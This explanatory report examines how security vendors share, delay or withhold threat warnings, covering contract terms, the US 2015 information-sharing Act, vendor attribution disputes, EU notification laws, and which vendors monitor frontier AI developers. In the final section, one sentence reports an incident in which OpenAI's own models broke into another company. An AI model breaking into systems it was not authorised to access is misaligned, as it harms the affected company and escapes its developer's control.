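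CrowdStrike's standard terms describe its platform as a "crowd-sourced environment" that benefits all customers. Customers agree that CrowdStrike may use data from their machines to analyse and attribute threats and warn other customers, as long as those other customers cannot tell whose data it was.

The terms do this by sorting the data into categories. "Customer Data", which the customer's machines generate and CrowdStrike's products collect, is confidential. "Threat Actor Data" is not treated as the customer's confidential information. It covers malicious files, web addresses, commands and techniques that may be connected with an intruder, but excludes anything that identifies the customer or contains personal data. CrowdStrike can therefore warn everyone about the address an intruder used, but cannot reveal which employee's laptop contacted it.

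When a customer leaves, CrowdStrike deletes that customer's Customer Data according to the retention period the customer bought. The deletion clause does not mention Threat Actor Data, so CrowdStrike can keep using what it learned from a former customer's break-in to protect others.

An indicator can still identify the victim. Attackers often register domains that imitate their target's name, so anyone who receives such a domain in a warning can guess the target. Under CrowdStrike's definitions, such a domain would probably fall outside the data that the company can share freely. Keeping the victim anonymous to other customers also doesn't hide it from the attacker. The BRICKSTORM intruders used a different file for each victim, so if a vendor published one file's fingerprint, they could work out which victim had found them.

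Google Cloud's *SecOps Service Specific Terms* allow Google to process customer data to improve its threat detection. Malware that a customer submits through Mandiant's products does not count as customer data, and Google may share it. Google also owns the indicators of compromise that Mandiant's consultants use. However, neither Google nor the client may publicly disclose that Mandiant's consultants are working for the client unless the other agrees.

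Microsoft's contract wording is more general. The April 2025 edition of its data protection addendum defines providing a product to include preventing and detecting problems and improving security, and it rules out using customers' data for advertising (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft issued a newer edition in November 2026. It describes reuse more directly in the documentation for Defender for Cloud, a product that protects cloud systems, where it says it uses "patterns and threat intelligence seen across multiple tenants" to improve detection.

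In 2024 the help page for Microsoft's EDR product also said that threat intelligence containing no customer-specific data "might be shared with other customers". The May 2026 version omits that sentence. This is weak evidence of a change in practice, since companies rewrite help pages for many reasons and Microsoft was still comparing tenants in the ConnectWise case that October.

CrowdStrike's standard terms apply only if the customer has no other valid agreement, so a large buyer may be able to negotiate different ones. A buyer that kept its own attack data out of the pool could still benefit from other customers' data. If many buyers did this, vendors would have less to share, which gives them a reason to refuse.

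### The 2015 Act

A contract binds only the vendor and its customer. A vendor that shares a finding with a rival or a government agency faces other legal risks. Regular exchanges between competitors can raise antitrust questions, someone may sue over the disclosure, and a journalist or competitor may ask the agency to release what it received.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that companies may share information about threats and defences with each other and with the federal government. The Act protects them from liability, including under antitrust law, and exempts the shared information from federal and state disclosure rules. Companies must remove information that identifies individuals. Mondaq, a publisher of law firms' articles,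 notes that the Act does not require companies to share information or to act on what they receive.

The Act also confirms that a company may let another private firm monitor its systems, which is a large part of what security vendors do. Vendors were already selling monitoring before 2015, so the Congressional Research Service seems too pessimistic when it warns that the market for such services may collapse without this authorisation. CrowdStrike's terms also require customers to confirm that they have authorised access to their systems where the law requires it, and the terms cite the main American laws on hacking and wiretapping.

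Congress set the Act to expire after ten years and has struggled to renew it. The dates below come from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), Inside Privacy, Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* and DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original term ended and the Act lapsed |
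| 12 November 2025 | Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | It expired again |
| 3 February 2026 | A new law extended it to 30 September 2026 and backdated the renewal to the first expiry |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill moved the expiry to 11 December 2026 |

As of early December 2026, the Act is in force only until the 11th. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that 35 business groups had asked Congress to put a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. The House version of the bill includes one and the Senate version does not.

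The main obstacle to a long renewal is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he wants any such renewal to bar the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Democrats won the Senate in November, so he will lose the chair in January 2027, after the current extension runs out.

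The lapses appear to have done little immediate damage. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that share intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change". Errol Weiss, security chief of the health-care sharing centre Health-ISAC, said the first lapse had almost no effect on sharing among its members, according to Paubox, an email security company. Both men want Congress to renew the Act, so they had reason to emphasise any harm.

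Still, the lapses were mild tests because one lasted six weeks, the other lasted a few days, and many companies probably expected Congress to renew the law. Daniel also thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share, an effect that would not be visible in the behaviour of existing members.

A permanent expiry would probably affect sharing between companies more than a vendor's comparison of data from its own customers. The vendor would still have its contracts with those customers, while two rivals would have to ask their lawyers again about antitrust and liability. Companies might then rely on vendors even more.

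### Rivals that warn each other

Security vendors need warnings too. FireEye disclosed the SolarWinds attack on 13 December 2020, and two days later Microsoft contacted CrowdStrike about abnormal activity that Microsoft had found in its own records from several months earlier. The activity spanned 17 hours and involved the account of a reseller that managed CrowdStrike's Microsoft Office licences. Someone had used the account to try to read CrowdStrike's email.

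The attempt failed, and CrowdStrike said it did not use Microsoft's email service. It searched its own systems and found no sign of a break-in. Its EDR software could not have recorded the attempt, because the reseller's account connected directly to Microsoft's cloud. CrowdStrike, itself a major security vendor, therefore depended on Microsoft, a competitor, to learn of the attempt. The warning came months later, once the SolarWinds disclosure had given companies a new reason to look.

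CrowdStrike had trouble checking which permissions resellers held in its Microsoft tenant. It built a tool to list them and released it free, so other companies, including non-customers, could make the same check.

That exchange was informal, but vendors have also set up regular ones. The low overlap between two vendors' lists suggests that they could learn a lot from each other. Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec founded the Cyber Threat Alliance in 2014. Members must contribute intelligence, which discourages companies from joining just to collect their rivals' findings. They also share some research with one another before publishing it, so that all members' products can detect the attack by the time the attackers read about it.

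Microsoft has a different arrangement for flaws in its own software. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), started in 2008, gives selected security companies details of a flaw shortly before Microsoft releases the fix, so that they can prepare detection rules. Without this head start, they would be racing attackers, who study each fix to find the flaw and then attack customers who haven't updated.

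Information detailed enough to detect an attack may also be enough to carry one out. In July 2025, after Chinese groups attacked organisations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software, Microsoft investigated whether somebody had leaked details from the programme. It then stopped giving code that demonstrates a flaw to companies in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government. These companies now get a general written description at the same time as the fix.

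The restriction does not prove a leak occurred. It probably makes one less likely in future, but customers of the affected Chinese vendors may have to wait longer for protection. MAPP now gives some members less than others because Microsoft cannot control what those members must tell their governments.

In June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike matched the different names they use for more than 80 hacking groups. For example, the group Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard is CrowdStrike's COZY BEAR. A customer with products from both companies can now tell more easily when two alerts concern the same group. But both companies kept their own names, and Google still uses different ones. Matched names may also cover slightly different sets of intrusions.

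### What governments add

Vendors and governments can fill gaps in each other's knowledge. Governments can learn about attackers from sources that vendors don't have, such as intercepted communications, while vendors have records from private networks that governments generally cannot watch.

One channel is Automated Indicator Sharing, which the US Department of Homeland Security created. Each participant sets up a server that receives indicators and automatically passes them to its security equipment. Participants can send indicators back, but most come from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2021, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added a more selective channel, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, whose first partners included Microsoft, Google Cloud, CrowdStrike and FireEye.

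Wiley Connect, a law firm's blog, credits the 2015 Act with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted American telecommunications networks. Companies worked with the FBI, and information about the attacks went to 80 other countries. The FBI official quoted in the blog praised the companies for letting the bureau's technical teams in. His remark is good evidence that cooperation helped, but it doesn't show that the companies would have refused without the Act.

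The American side of this exchange has since weakened. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and Daniel told Roll Call that the agency was sending fewer alerts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which maintains a public database of software flaws, now adds explanatory detail to only some of them. Daniel blamed lower "staffing and dollars" for both changes.

The federal government also stopped supporting MS-ISAC, the centre for state and local governments, according to a headline carried by SecureWorld's *Congress Moves to End Shutdown*. MS-ISAC turned to membership fees, which a large city can pay. A large city can also buy a vendor's threat-hunting service, but a small town may not be able to afford either. The cuts therefore make vendors more important, but they don't make vendors' services available to everyone who used the public one.

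The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require security firms and cloud providers, which gather threat information from many customers, to share it under the Act. A 2022 law already provides for certain organisations to report cyber incidents and ransom payments to the government. Those reports go in one direction and describe past events, whereas threat indicators can be shared continually in all directions and may prevent the next attack.

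A duty to share would address one of the main objections to vendor hubs, which is that private companies decide what the public gets to know. One drawback is that foreign customers might not want an American vendor to collect their telemetry if the vendor had to pass some of it to the American government. Requiring vendors to send only attack data, as CrowdStrike's terms define it, would reduce that concern, though customers would still have to trust the vendor to separate that data from the rest.

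The definitions in the Act need attention. The Act does not explicitly cover edge devices, which spies have used to avoid EDR, and it does not mention AI. Daniel thinks the existing wording arguably covers much of what AI companies need to share, but he would add terms such as "distillation attacks", in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model to copy its abilities.

### What ISACs do that vendors don't

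Vendors are probably better hubs for anything a computer can match, such as an address or a sequence of commands. They have the records, they can act in minutes, and the victim doesn't have to come forward. They are less effective at reaching organisations that aren't their customers.

An ISAC can reach its members whichever products they use. If a vendor spots an attack at two banks, those banks can alert the others through their ISAC, provided their contracts allow it. Google Cloud's terms let customers use the threat intelligence they buy to protect themselves, but generally bar them from sharing it with any third party and require them to delete it when the subscription ends. Similarly, CrowdStrike licenses its own material in an incident report only for the customer's internal use.

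These clauses still let a customer describe what it found in its own logs. But the comparison with other victims may be the most useful part of a vendor's report, and the customer is least free to pass that on. The vendor combines information from all its customers and sells the result back to them. Vendors publish some findings free, as Mandiant did with its rules for detecting BRICKSTORM, but organisations that don't pay usually have to wait until the vendor chooses to publish.

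ISACs charge for membership too, and their members can be just as slow to disclose an attack. They are strongest in matters that telemetry doesn't record. A hospital that has to disconnect an infected scanner can ask other hospitals how they kept treating patients. Members can also rehearse an attack together or discuss which vendor's advice worked. A vendor knows what happened on the scanner's network, but it may know little about running a radiology department, and it has an obvious interest in any answer about its own product.

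Belonging to an ISAC also makes an organisation less dependent on one vendor's judgement. CrowdStrike does not promise to find every threat, and for most claims it limits its liability to the fees the customer paid for the product. These terms are ordinary, but they mean a vendor can miss an attack on hundreds of customers and owe them very little. If all of a bank's peers use the same vendor, they may all lack the records needed to discover the mistake. An ISAC whose members use several vendors at least has a chance of hearing about the attack, because one of those vendors may have caught it.

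## What makes a vendor warn, delay or stay silent?

A vendor that detects an attack has to decide whom to tell. It can warn the victims, inform a government, pass indicators to other vendors, publish a report, name the country it holds responsible, or do any combination of these. Vendors rarely explain such decisions, so much of the evidence comes from former employees and the few internal arguments that reporters have uncovered. One of the best documented of these arguments concerned Hotmail, Microsoft's free email service.

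### The Hotmail victims

In May 2011 the security company Trend Micro announced that it had found a malicious program in an email sent to someone in Taiwan. The program used a flaw in Microsoft's web pages to make Hotmail secretly forward the recipient's incoming mail to the attacker. Trend Micro found more than a thousand victims. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the announcement and began its own investigation.

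*Former Employees Say Microsoft Failed to Warn Victims of Chinese Email Hack* (Fortune, 2015), a Reuters report, relied largely on unnamed former employees. They said Microsoft's experts concluded that the Chinese authorities were responsible for the hack. Some of the email interception began in July 2009. The victims included Tibetan leaders, leaders of the Uighurs (a mostly Muslim people from north-western China), Japanese and African diplomats, and human rights lawyers inside China.

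The argument over whether to tell the users reached Scott Charney, Microsoft's top security official, and Brad Smith, then its general counsel. The company decided to make the users choose new passwords without telling them why. The former employees thought the hackers had probably already got into some victims' computers and could watch them type the new passwords.

Reuters interviewed five of the victims. Most remembered the password reset, but none had realised that someone might have read their email. "I thought it was normal, everybody gets it," said a Uighur émigré who had left family behind in China. Knake recommends forced resets to get a user's attention, but he assumes an explanation comes with them. Without an explanation, the émigré had no reason to warn the people who had written to him.

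Two people familiar with the discussions said one reason executives gave for keeping quiet was fear of angering the Chinese government. A person familiar with Smith's and Charney's thinking said fear of reprisals played a part because of the possible effect on customers. Microsoft gave different reasons in its statement. It said neither it nor the US government could identify the source of the attacks, which came from more than one country. It also said it had considered the effect on any later investigation and believed a reset was the fastest way to secure the accounts. Quartz's *Microsoft disputes that it covered up China’s relentless hacking of separatist activists* added the company's response to an earlier article about the Reuters report.

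Microsoft confirmed the most important fact, that it never told the users someone had collected their mail. The evidence about its motives is weaker because it comes from anonymous sources, although several of them gave similar accounts. Doubt about the attacker's identity was a good reason not to name China, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft also decided against a general warning that named no government.

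On 30 December 2015, Microsoft adopted its policy of warning users about state attacks, after Reuters had repeatedly asked for comment. The company declined to say whether the requests had influenced its decision. The timing suggests they did, but Microsoft was also under pressure to match competitors that already had similar policies.

### What a discovery is worth

A vendor has a commercial reason to warn a paying customer. If the customer first hears of a break-in from the FBI, it may question why it pays the vendor. Warning other organisations can also bring in business. ThreatConnect, an American threat intelligence company, said it tries to alert any organisation whose web address attackers are imitating, even if it isn't a client. These alerts cost ThreatConnect little and introduce it to possible buyers.

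A public report can reach many more buyers. Romanosky (2017), of the American research organisation RAND, argued in *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Attacks* that identifying state-backed hackers brings a company prestige and press coverage, which increase demand for its services. Guerrero-Saade (2016), then a researcher at the Moscow-based vendor Kaspersky, similarly described a public report in *The ethics and perils of APT research* as a "PR-coup" intended to attract customers for the company's private reports and win its rivals' respect.

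In 2015, ThreatConnect published a report on a Chinese hacking group. According to CyberScoop's *In the opaque world of government hacking, private firms grapple with allegiances*, the Wall Street Journal covered it on its front page just as Barack Obama was meeting China's president, Xi Jinping. ThreatConnect had briefed US agencies beforehand. Its research director said the company decided what to publish by weighing new insights into attackers' methods against the effects of disclosure.

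### Whose attacks reach the public

If reports are partly advertising, vendors may prefer to write about attacks that interest their buyers. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay tested this in *A tale of two cybers* using 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial vendors and 71 from independent research centres. They expected vendors to favour unusual techniques, prominent victims and well-known attackers. Charities, activists and journalists can rarely afford expensive security products, and attackers can often get into their accounts with simple methods.

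Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed a targeted threat to civil society, and just 22 made it their main subject. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets. The two kinds of source also differed in which governments they blamed for attacks on civil society:

| Government blamed | Commercial reports | Independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| China, Russia or Iran | 35 | 6 |
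| Other governments | 5 | 11 |

The independent reports described attacks by Ethiopia, Mexico and several Gulf states, none of which appeared in the commercial ones.

The researchers also examined 57 commercial reports on the Russian group APT28. Only 15 mentioned civil society, although it made up 21% of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns and 36% in another. SecureWorks, which measured the 36%, first published on this phishing one day after CrowdStrike revealed that APT28 had broken into the Democratic National Committee. Maschmeyer and colleagues take the timing as a sign that a famous victim made the subject worth publishing. That may be right, but SecureWorks could also reasonably have thought that the public now needed the information more.

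The 13% figure doesn't prove bias by itself, because nobody knows what share of all state attacks are aimed at civil society. Vendors may also write little about these attacks because they rarely see them. An activist group without EDR sends no telemetry to an EDR vendor. Money would still be the underlying cause, but it would affect where the vendor has sensors rather than what it decides to publish. The comparison group is also biased, since the independent centres specialise in civil society. Deibert directs the most prominent one, Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto. The researchers acknowledge the bias in their comparison group, and say that their statistics are consistent with their theory but don't rule out other explanations.

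Public reports are also a poor guide to private warnings, because a platform operator can warn people whom no vendor writes about. Apart from three operations in Egypt, the commercial reports contained no attacks on civil society in Africa or South America, but Google sent its warnings to users in 149 countries in a single quarter of 2019. Only 127 of the United Nations' 193 members are outside those two continents, so at least 20 or so of the 149 countries were probably in Africa or South America. Google did not say how many of the recipients were activists or journalists.

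The study therefore supports only the conclusion that public reports give a distorted picture of whom states attack. It doesn't show that vendors leave poorer victims unwarned. The distortion can still harm a small charity that can't afford private intelligence and has to rely on what vendors publish. Maschmeyer told Cybersecurity Dive that organisations relying only on public reports see just part of the activity.

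### Reasons to wait

Vendors want to protect their ways of detecting an attacker, which is why Google sends its warnings in batches. Public reports carry a larger risk. FireEye once wrote about an attack technique that researchers later connected with Black Lambert, a group now commonly linked to the CIA. According to Kaspersky, the exposure seemed to drive the hackers underground. Guerrero-Saade notes that vendors' public reports often omit malware details that could lead to further discoveries, but a vendor can still give those details to the victim.

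Investigators may also need months to establish that a state is involved. Sean Sullivan of the Finnish vendor F-Secure told CyberScoop that researchers found Regin, a sophisticated spying tool, in pieces. They found one piece because it conflicted with a Microsoft update on a customer's server, and many months passed before anyone thought it was part of a larger spying operation. A vendor in that position can remove the file immediately but doesn't yet have grounds for a nation-state notification.

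Clients may not want anyone to name a state as the attacker. Some cyber insurance policies exclude acts of war, so blaming a foreign government could cost the victim its payout. A lawyer quoted by Channel Dive said he was examining this question for several clients. This risk gives a victim reason to want the attacker's identity kept out of a public report, and perhaps out of a written private one, but it gives the vendor no reason to hide the break-in from the client.

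Vendors often tell governments about state hacking before the public learns of it, and sometimes before the victim does. SecureWorks, FireEye, McAfee, Trend Micro and ThreatConnect told CyberScoop that they had notified officials before publishing important reports on state hacking. A former Microsoft employee said Microsoft had sometimes told the US government about an attack before anyone told the victim. When CyberScoop asked Microsoft about its dealings with governments, the company did not answer the question and sent links to its policy on software flaws.

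Advance notice of a vendor's report can help officials protect victims as well as their own spying operations. A former US intelligence official said that such notice had sometimes given the government more time to remove its tools and take down its infrastructure before a report appeared. The official knew of no case in which the government had asked a company outright not to publish.

Law enforcement can also formally delay an announcement. In 2024 the US Justice Department twice allowed the phone company AT&T to postpone disclosing the theft of customers' call records. AT&T, which was the victim rather than a security vendor, learned of the theft in April, and the public learned of it in July.

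A mistake does the most harm when a vendor publicly names a state. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the US government blamed on North Korea, credible security companies offered competing explanations. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the weeks of uncertainty undermined efforts to hold North Korea accountable. Romanosky adds that a premature accusation can push a government to respond publicly before it is ready, and that the company that made it doesn't bear the diplomatic consequences.

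He suggested that an independent international body could set common standards for naming attackers. RAND had made a similar proposal in *Stateless Attribution*, a study that Microsoft sponsored. Microsoft had an interest in the idea because such a body could take over some of the risk of accusing a government that Microsoft does business with.

### Palo Alto Networks and China

That risk was central to a dispute in February 2026. Unit 42, the threat intelligence arm of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, published a report on a group it called TGR-STA-1030. Over the previous year, the group had broken into at least 70 government and infrastructure organisations in 37 countries. Unit 42 described the group as "a state-aligned group that operates out of Asia" but did not name the state.

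Reuters then reported that a draft had linked the hackers to Beijing. Two unnamed people quoted in the version carried by Insurance Journal (2026) said executives had ordered the change because they feared retaliation against staff in China or clients elsewhere. The previous month, Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using security software from about 15 American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks. The company lists five offices in China, according to The Jakarta Post (2026), and more than 70 people there name it as their employer on LinkedIn.

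Palo Alto Networks first replied, "Attribution is irrelevant." Its communications chief, Nicole Hockin, later said the wording had nothing to do with China's purchasing rules and called any suggestion otherwise "speculative and false". She said the company chose its language to best inform and protect governments.

The published report is consistent with the sources' account but doesn't prove it. Unit 42 lists much of the evidence one would expect in a report that blamed China. The hackers' working hours matched the time zone that includes Beijing, one of them used the name "JackMa", and the file they sent to victims was originally called "DiaoYu", Chinese for fishing. They sometimes connected directly from a network called AS9808. Unit 42 says only that it belongs to an internet provider in the group's region, but public registers list it under China Mobile. Unit 42 also explains that foreign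 spies would be unlikely to send their traffic through a country that inspects and censors it.

Unit 42's caution may have a technical reason, since it uses the prefix "TGR-STA" for groups that it is still trying to connect to a specific organisation. But a vendor can be sure of the country without knowing which agency or contractor is involved, and Palo Alto Networks had blamed China for other attacks as recently as September 2025. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the rival vendor SentinelOne, said that his company linked similar activity to China. On balance, the evidence suggests that Palo Alto Networks could have said more, but the evidence about why it held back is still limited to two anonymous sources and a denial.

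Unit 42 says that before publishing, it privately notified the affected organisations, offered them help and gave indicators to other vendors. It does not say when it notified them, which matters because it had been investigating the group since February 2025 and the hackers stayed inside several organisations for months. It also does not say whether the private notices named China. Knowing the attacker's country could help a ministry judge which negotiations the theft might affect.

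Critics were more concerned about the public. The Strategist's *If we can’t name China’s cyberattacks, we lose trust in ourselves* argued that technology companies need to consider the national interest as well as their financial interests. Thomas Rid, who studies the history of naming hackers, pointed out that a company with local staff also has to consider their safety. Staff safety is a stronger reason for silence than lost sales, but an outsider can't easily tell which one persuaded the executives.

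Palo Alto Networks left China's name out of its report on the hacking but still faced further trouble there. On 6 August 2026, the Chinese internet regulator announced a security review of the company's products. Xinhua's *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products* (2026) described the review as a measure to protect critical infrastructure. The regulator did not mention the hacking report or any particular flaw. Paganini (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks Faces China Cybersecurity Review Amid Rising Tech Tensions*, connects the review with China's efforts to replace foreign security products with domestic ones. The company said the review had not affected its ability to serve customers in the region.

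### Operations by friendly governments

Western vendors face a different pressure when the hackers may work for their own government or an ally. *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Incidents* (Romanosky and Boudreaux, 2021) found that American threat intelligence companies avoid openly attributing operations to the US government. At the time, the Council on Foreign Relations publicly listed the United States as a suspected sponsor of 22 incidents.

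People in the industry have described holding back reports on American and allied operations. Ronald Prins, who founded the Dutch company Fox-IT, said in 2014 that it had not published what it knew about the Regin malware because doing so might interfere with American and British intelligence operations. A former CrowdStrike employee told CyberScoop that the company had no explicit rule but had decided years earlier that being first to write about such operations was "not an advantageous thing to do". CrowdStrike declined to comment. FireEye would not expose certain activities by "friendlies", such as an operation to spy on suspected terrorists.

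There are exceptions. Symantec, an American company, published an analysis of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged an Iranian nuclear plant. The company did not name a government, but it pointed out that few attackers could have built the malware. In 2015 Kaspersky exposed the Equation Group, now widely believed to be part of the US National Security Agency, and Symantec then published further evidence from its own customers' networks. Symantec's many customers in the Middle East had good reason to want this information.

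A vendor that stays silent in public may still protect its customers. Every company that answered CyberScoop's questions said it blocks threats regardless of who is behind them. SecureWorks, for example, said it protected its clients from suspected American malware, although it did not appear to have published anything about a known American or allied group. McAfee added the indicators from Kaspersky's reports to its own antivirus product without announcing it. But customers whose antivirus software deletes an unexplained file may never learn that a government was interested in them.

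Most of this evidence dates from 2021 or earlier, and companies' practices may have changed since. It also can't show how much of the gap is deliberate. American vendors may see fewer American operations because those operations target countries where the vendors have few customers, or because the tools are harder to detect. Trend Micro told CyberScoop that it had not seen any malware attributed specifically to the intelligence agencies of the United States and its closest English-speaking allies.

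Vendors in other countries face political problems too. Guerrero-Saade warned that people would see a company that exposed another country's spies as an aggressor acting for its own government. The company could lose public contracts, and any of its researchers from the exposed country could be called traitors. The United States later banned Kaspersky's products because of the company's ties to Russia, though Kaspersky denies that Russian spies use the company. An organisation worried about several governments therefore has a reason to use vendors from more than one country, but each extra vendor gains access to its systems.

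Robert Lee, a former NSA official who runs the security company Dragos, thinks vendors should adopt a public and consistent policy on what they publish. He thinks the origin of an attack should not affect the decision to publish, but that a vendor might reasonably make an exception if the targets were extremists. With such a policy, customers would at least know in advance which attacks their vendor might not report.

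### When the vendor's own product was the way in

A vendor has another reason to say little when attackers got in through its own product, because a warning may reveal the vendor's mistake and give customers grounds to complain, sue or leave. In the Hotmail case, an honest explanation would have had to mention the flaw in Microsoft's web pages. None of the people Reuters quoted said that embarrassment influenced the decision, but Microsoft had to weigh its customers' safety while its own reputation was at stake.

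Microsoft's handling of the Exchange Online signing key theft provides stronger evidence. On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published a blog post about how Storm-0558 had probably obtained the key. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that the post was inaccurate, but did not correct it until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. In the four months between, customers who relied on the post had a more reassuring account than the evidence supported.

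Brad Smith, Microsoft's general counsel during the Hotmail debate and now its president, told a congressional committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the Board's report. The delay was in Microsoft's explanation of the intrusion, since it had notified the victims within weeks. A vendor can also have a less direct conflict of interest, as when it charges extra for the logs that would reveal a failure in its own service.

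A vendor finds it harder to stay silent when a second company has independently seen the attack. Trend Micro found the Hotmail flaw independently, and in the ConnectWise campaign Huntress published its findings the day after the main attack. Each could tell the public that there were victims, although neither could have identified all of them.

### What the law requires

No general American law, including the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, requires a security vendor to warn everyone it sees a nation-state attacking. Data-breach laws in individual U.S. states do apply to some suppliers. In California, for example, a company that holds personal information belonging to another business must tell that business immediately after discovering a breach. Police can delay the notice if it would impede a criminal investigation.

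The European Union has gone further, through three laws that cover different situations:

| Law | Who must tell whom |
|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | A supplier that processes personal data for a customer must tell the customer of a breach without undue delay |
| NIS2 Directive | Cloud providers, managed security firms and other covered companies must tell customers that a significant threat may affect what they can do about it and, where appropriate, describe the threat |
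| Cyber Resilience Act | The maker of a digital product must inform affected users when attackers are exploiting a flaw in it |

The Cyber Resilience Act applies most directly when attackers got in through the vendor's own product. From 11 September 2026, it requires makers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting to the authorities, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The Act mainly covers products that customers install or connect, such as firewalls, while NIS2 covers cloud services.

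These duties leave room for judgement because a company has to decide whether a threat is significant and whether describing it is appropriate, and it may have the only evidence. NIS2 is a directive, so each member state has to write it into its own law. None of the three laws requires a vendor to tell the victim which government was responsible.

Model weights are not normally personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation would not require a supplier to notify their developer merely because someone had copied them. The developer would have to rely on NIS2, if it applied, or on its contract with the supplier. If a security vendor found signs of the theft while investigating a break-in elsewhere, and the developer was not its customer, these laws generally would not require the vendor to warn the developer.

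## Which vendors watch frontier AI developers, and what have they found?

Whether an AI developer would hear about a theft therefore depends a good deal on which vendors it employs and which of its machines they can monitor. Developers have little reason to publish these details, since an attacker could use them to work out where to hide. But they must name some suppliers for other purposes, and a few more names have come out after incidents.

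### What is public about the suppliers

AI developers publish lists of sub-processors, the outside companies that handle their customers' data. OpenAI's list, updated in July 2026, includes six cloud infrastructure providers: Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave and Cerebras. Cloudflare delivers web traffic, and Okta and WorkOS handle sign-in.

Okta is listed because its Auth0 service checks the identity of OpenAI's users, and WorkOS because it connects business customers' own sign-in systems to ChatGPT. Neither entry shows how OpenAI's employees sign in, and Microsoft's entry covers cloud computing, not staff email. A company whose EDR software runs on staff laptops doesn't need to be on the list if it never handles customer data.

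The supplier list from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the same limits. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives changes to companies' terms, has a copy from 21 July that names 20 suppliers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft provide cloud infrastructure, Cloudflare routes traffic, and WorkOS handles single sign-on for business customers. Several others check users for fraud, but none of the 20 is listed as protecting staff laptops. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* names SpaceX as another supplier of computing power to Anthropic.

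In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that CrowdStrike was among the outside advisers helping it investigate an incident in which OpenAI's own models had broken into another company. This is the clearest public link between a developer and a security vendor. It confirms that CrowdStrike has worked for OpenAI as an incident responder, but not that OpenAI runs CrowdStrike's EDR software.

Vendors' advertising is less reliable evidence. SentinelOne's chief executive told investors that the company, which sells EDR software, secures "the pioneers building frontier AI models", but did not name them (SentinelOne, 2026). A CrowdStrike executive said that "the frontier labs choose CrowdStrike", but the quote comes from an announcement that CrowdStrike had put an Anthropic model into its own product (CrowdStrike, 2026). CrowdStrike (2025) also announced joint work with Meta on protecting other companies'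 AI systems, which doesn't show that Meta uses CrowdStrike on its own machines.

Google runs its own cloud, email and sign-in services and owns Mandiant, so it can do for Google DeepMind much of what other developers buy. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which controls the Colossus computing clusters. Owning the infrastructure does not show which vendor makes the endpoint security software on it, for xAI or for Meta.

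Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare all serve both OpenAI and Anthropic, so each could in principle notice the same attacker at both. A vendor that serves only some of the developers is much less likely to notice an attacker at more than one. If it serves two of the five developers discussed here, and an attacker breaks into two of the five at random, the vendor serves both victims in only one of the ten possible pairs.

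### What each kind of vendor could see

A vendor can also serve a developer without seeing the part of the developer's systems that an attacker has reached. The last column of the table is an inference from how these products work, and a developer's choices could improve or worsen any of these views.

| Part of the developer's systems | Who could observe it | Likely quality of the view |
|---|---|---|
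| Staff laptops | EDR vendor | Good while the software is running |
| Email and sign-in | Email provider, email filter, identity provider | Good for phishing and strange sign-ins, poor when an intruder behaves like the account's owner |
| Code repositories | Hosting company, or a vendor that collects its logs | Fair, because a thief's download can look like an employee's |
| Office network | Firewall maker, network monitoring vendor | Patchy, since many devices cannot run EDR |
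| Cloud control systems, which create machines and set permissions | Cloud provider, or a vendor that collects its logs | Good for recording changes, weaker for judging which ones are suspicious |
| Training and inference clusters, which build and run models | Cloud provider or data-centre owner, and an EDR vendor if the developer installs its software | Fair from outside the machines, often poor inside them |
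| Weight storage | Cloud provider | Good if the developer has turned on access logs, though the provider may not know which files matter |
| Suppliers | The suppliers' own vendors | Usually poor for the developer and its vendors |

Security vendors may not be able to see inside a developer's clusters, because the developer has reasons not to install security software there. The software uses some computing power, and a faulty update like CrowdStrike's in 2024 could stop an expensive training run. Without the software, a cloud provider can still see when machines start, which accounts control them and how much data leaves, but it may not be able to tell whether a program inside a machine is training a model or copying one.

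When a developer uses several clouds, each provider sees even less of its activity. Amazon's records do not cover the machines the developer rents from Google, and neither company can see the staff laptop an intruder may have used to reach both. Only the developer, or a security vendor it pays, can collect all of those records.

### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Developers may hesitate to give a vendor that much access, because several of their suppliers compete with them. Google rents computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI while Google DeepMind builds rival models. If either company hired Google's Mandiant after a break-in, a competitor's employees would examine its most sensitive systems. A contract could bar Google from sharing the findings with its AI staff, but the developer would have to trust Google to comply.

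Anthropic has a similar arrangement with SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. Particle News reported that Anthropic leases the Colossus clusters by the month, so a competitor's parent company owns machines on which Anthropic's models may run.

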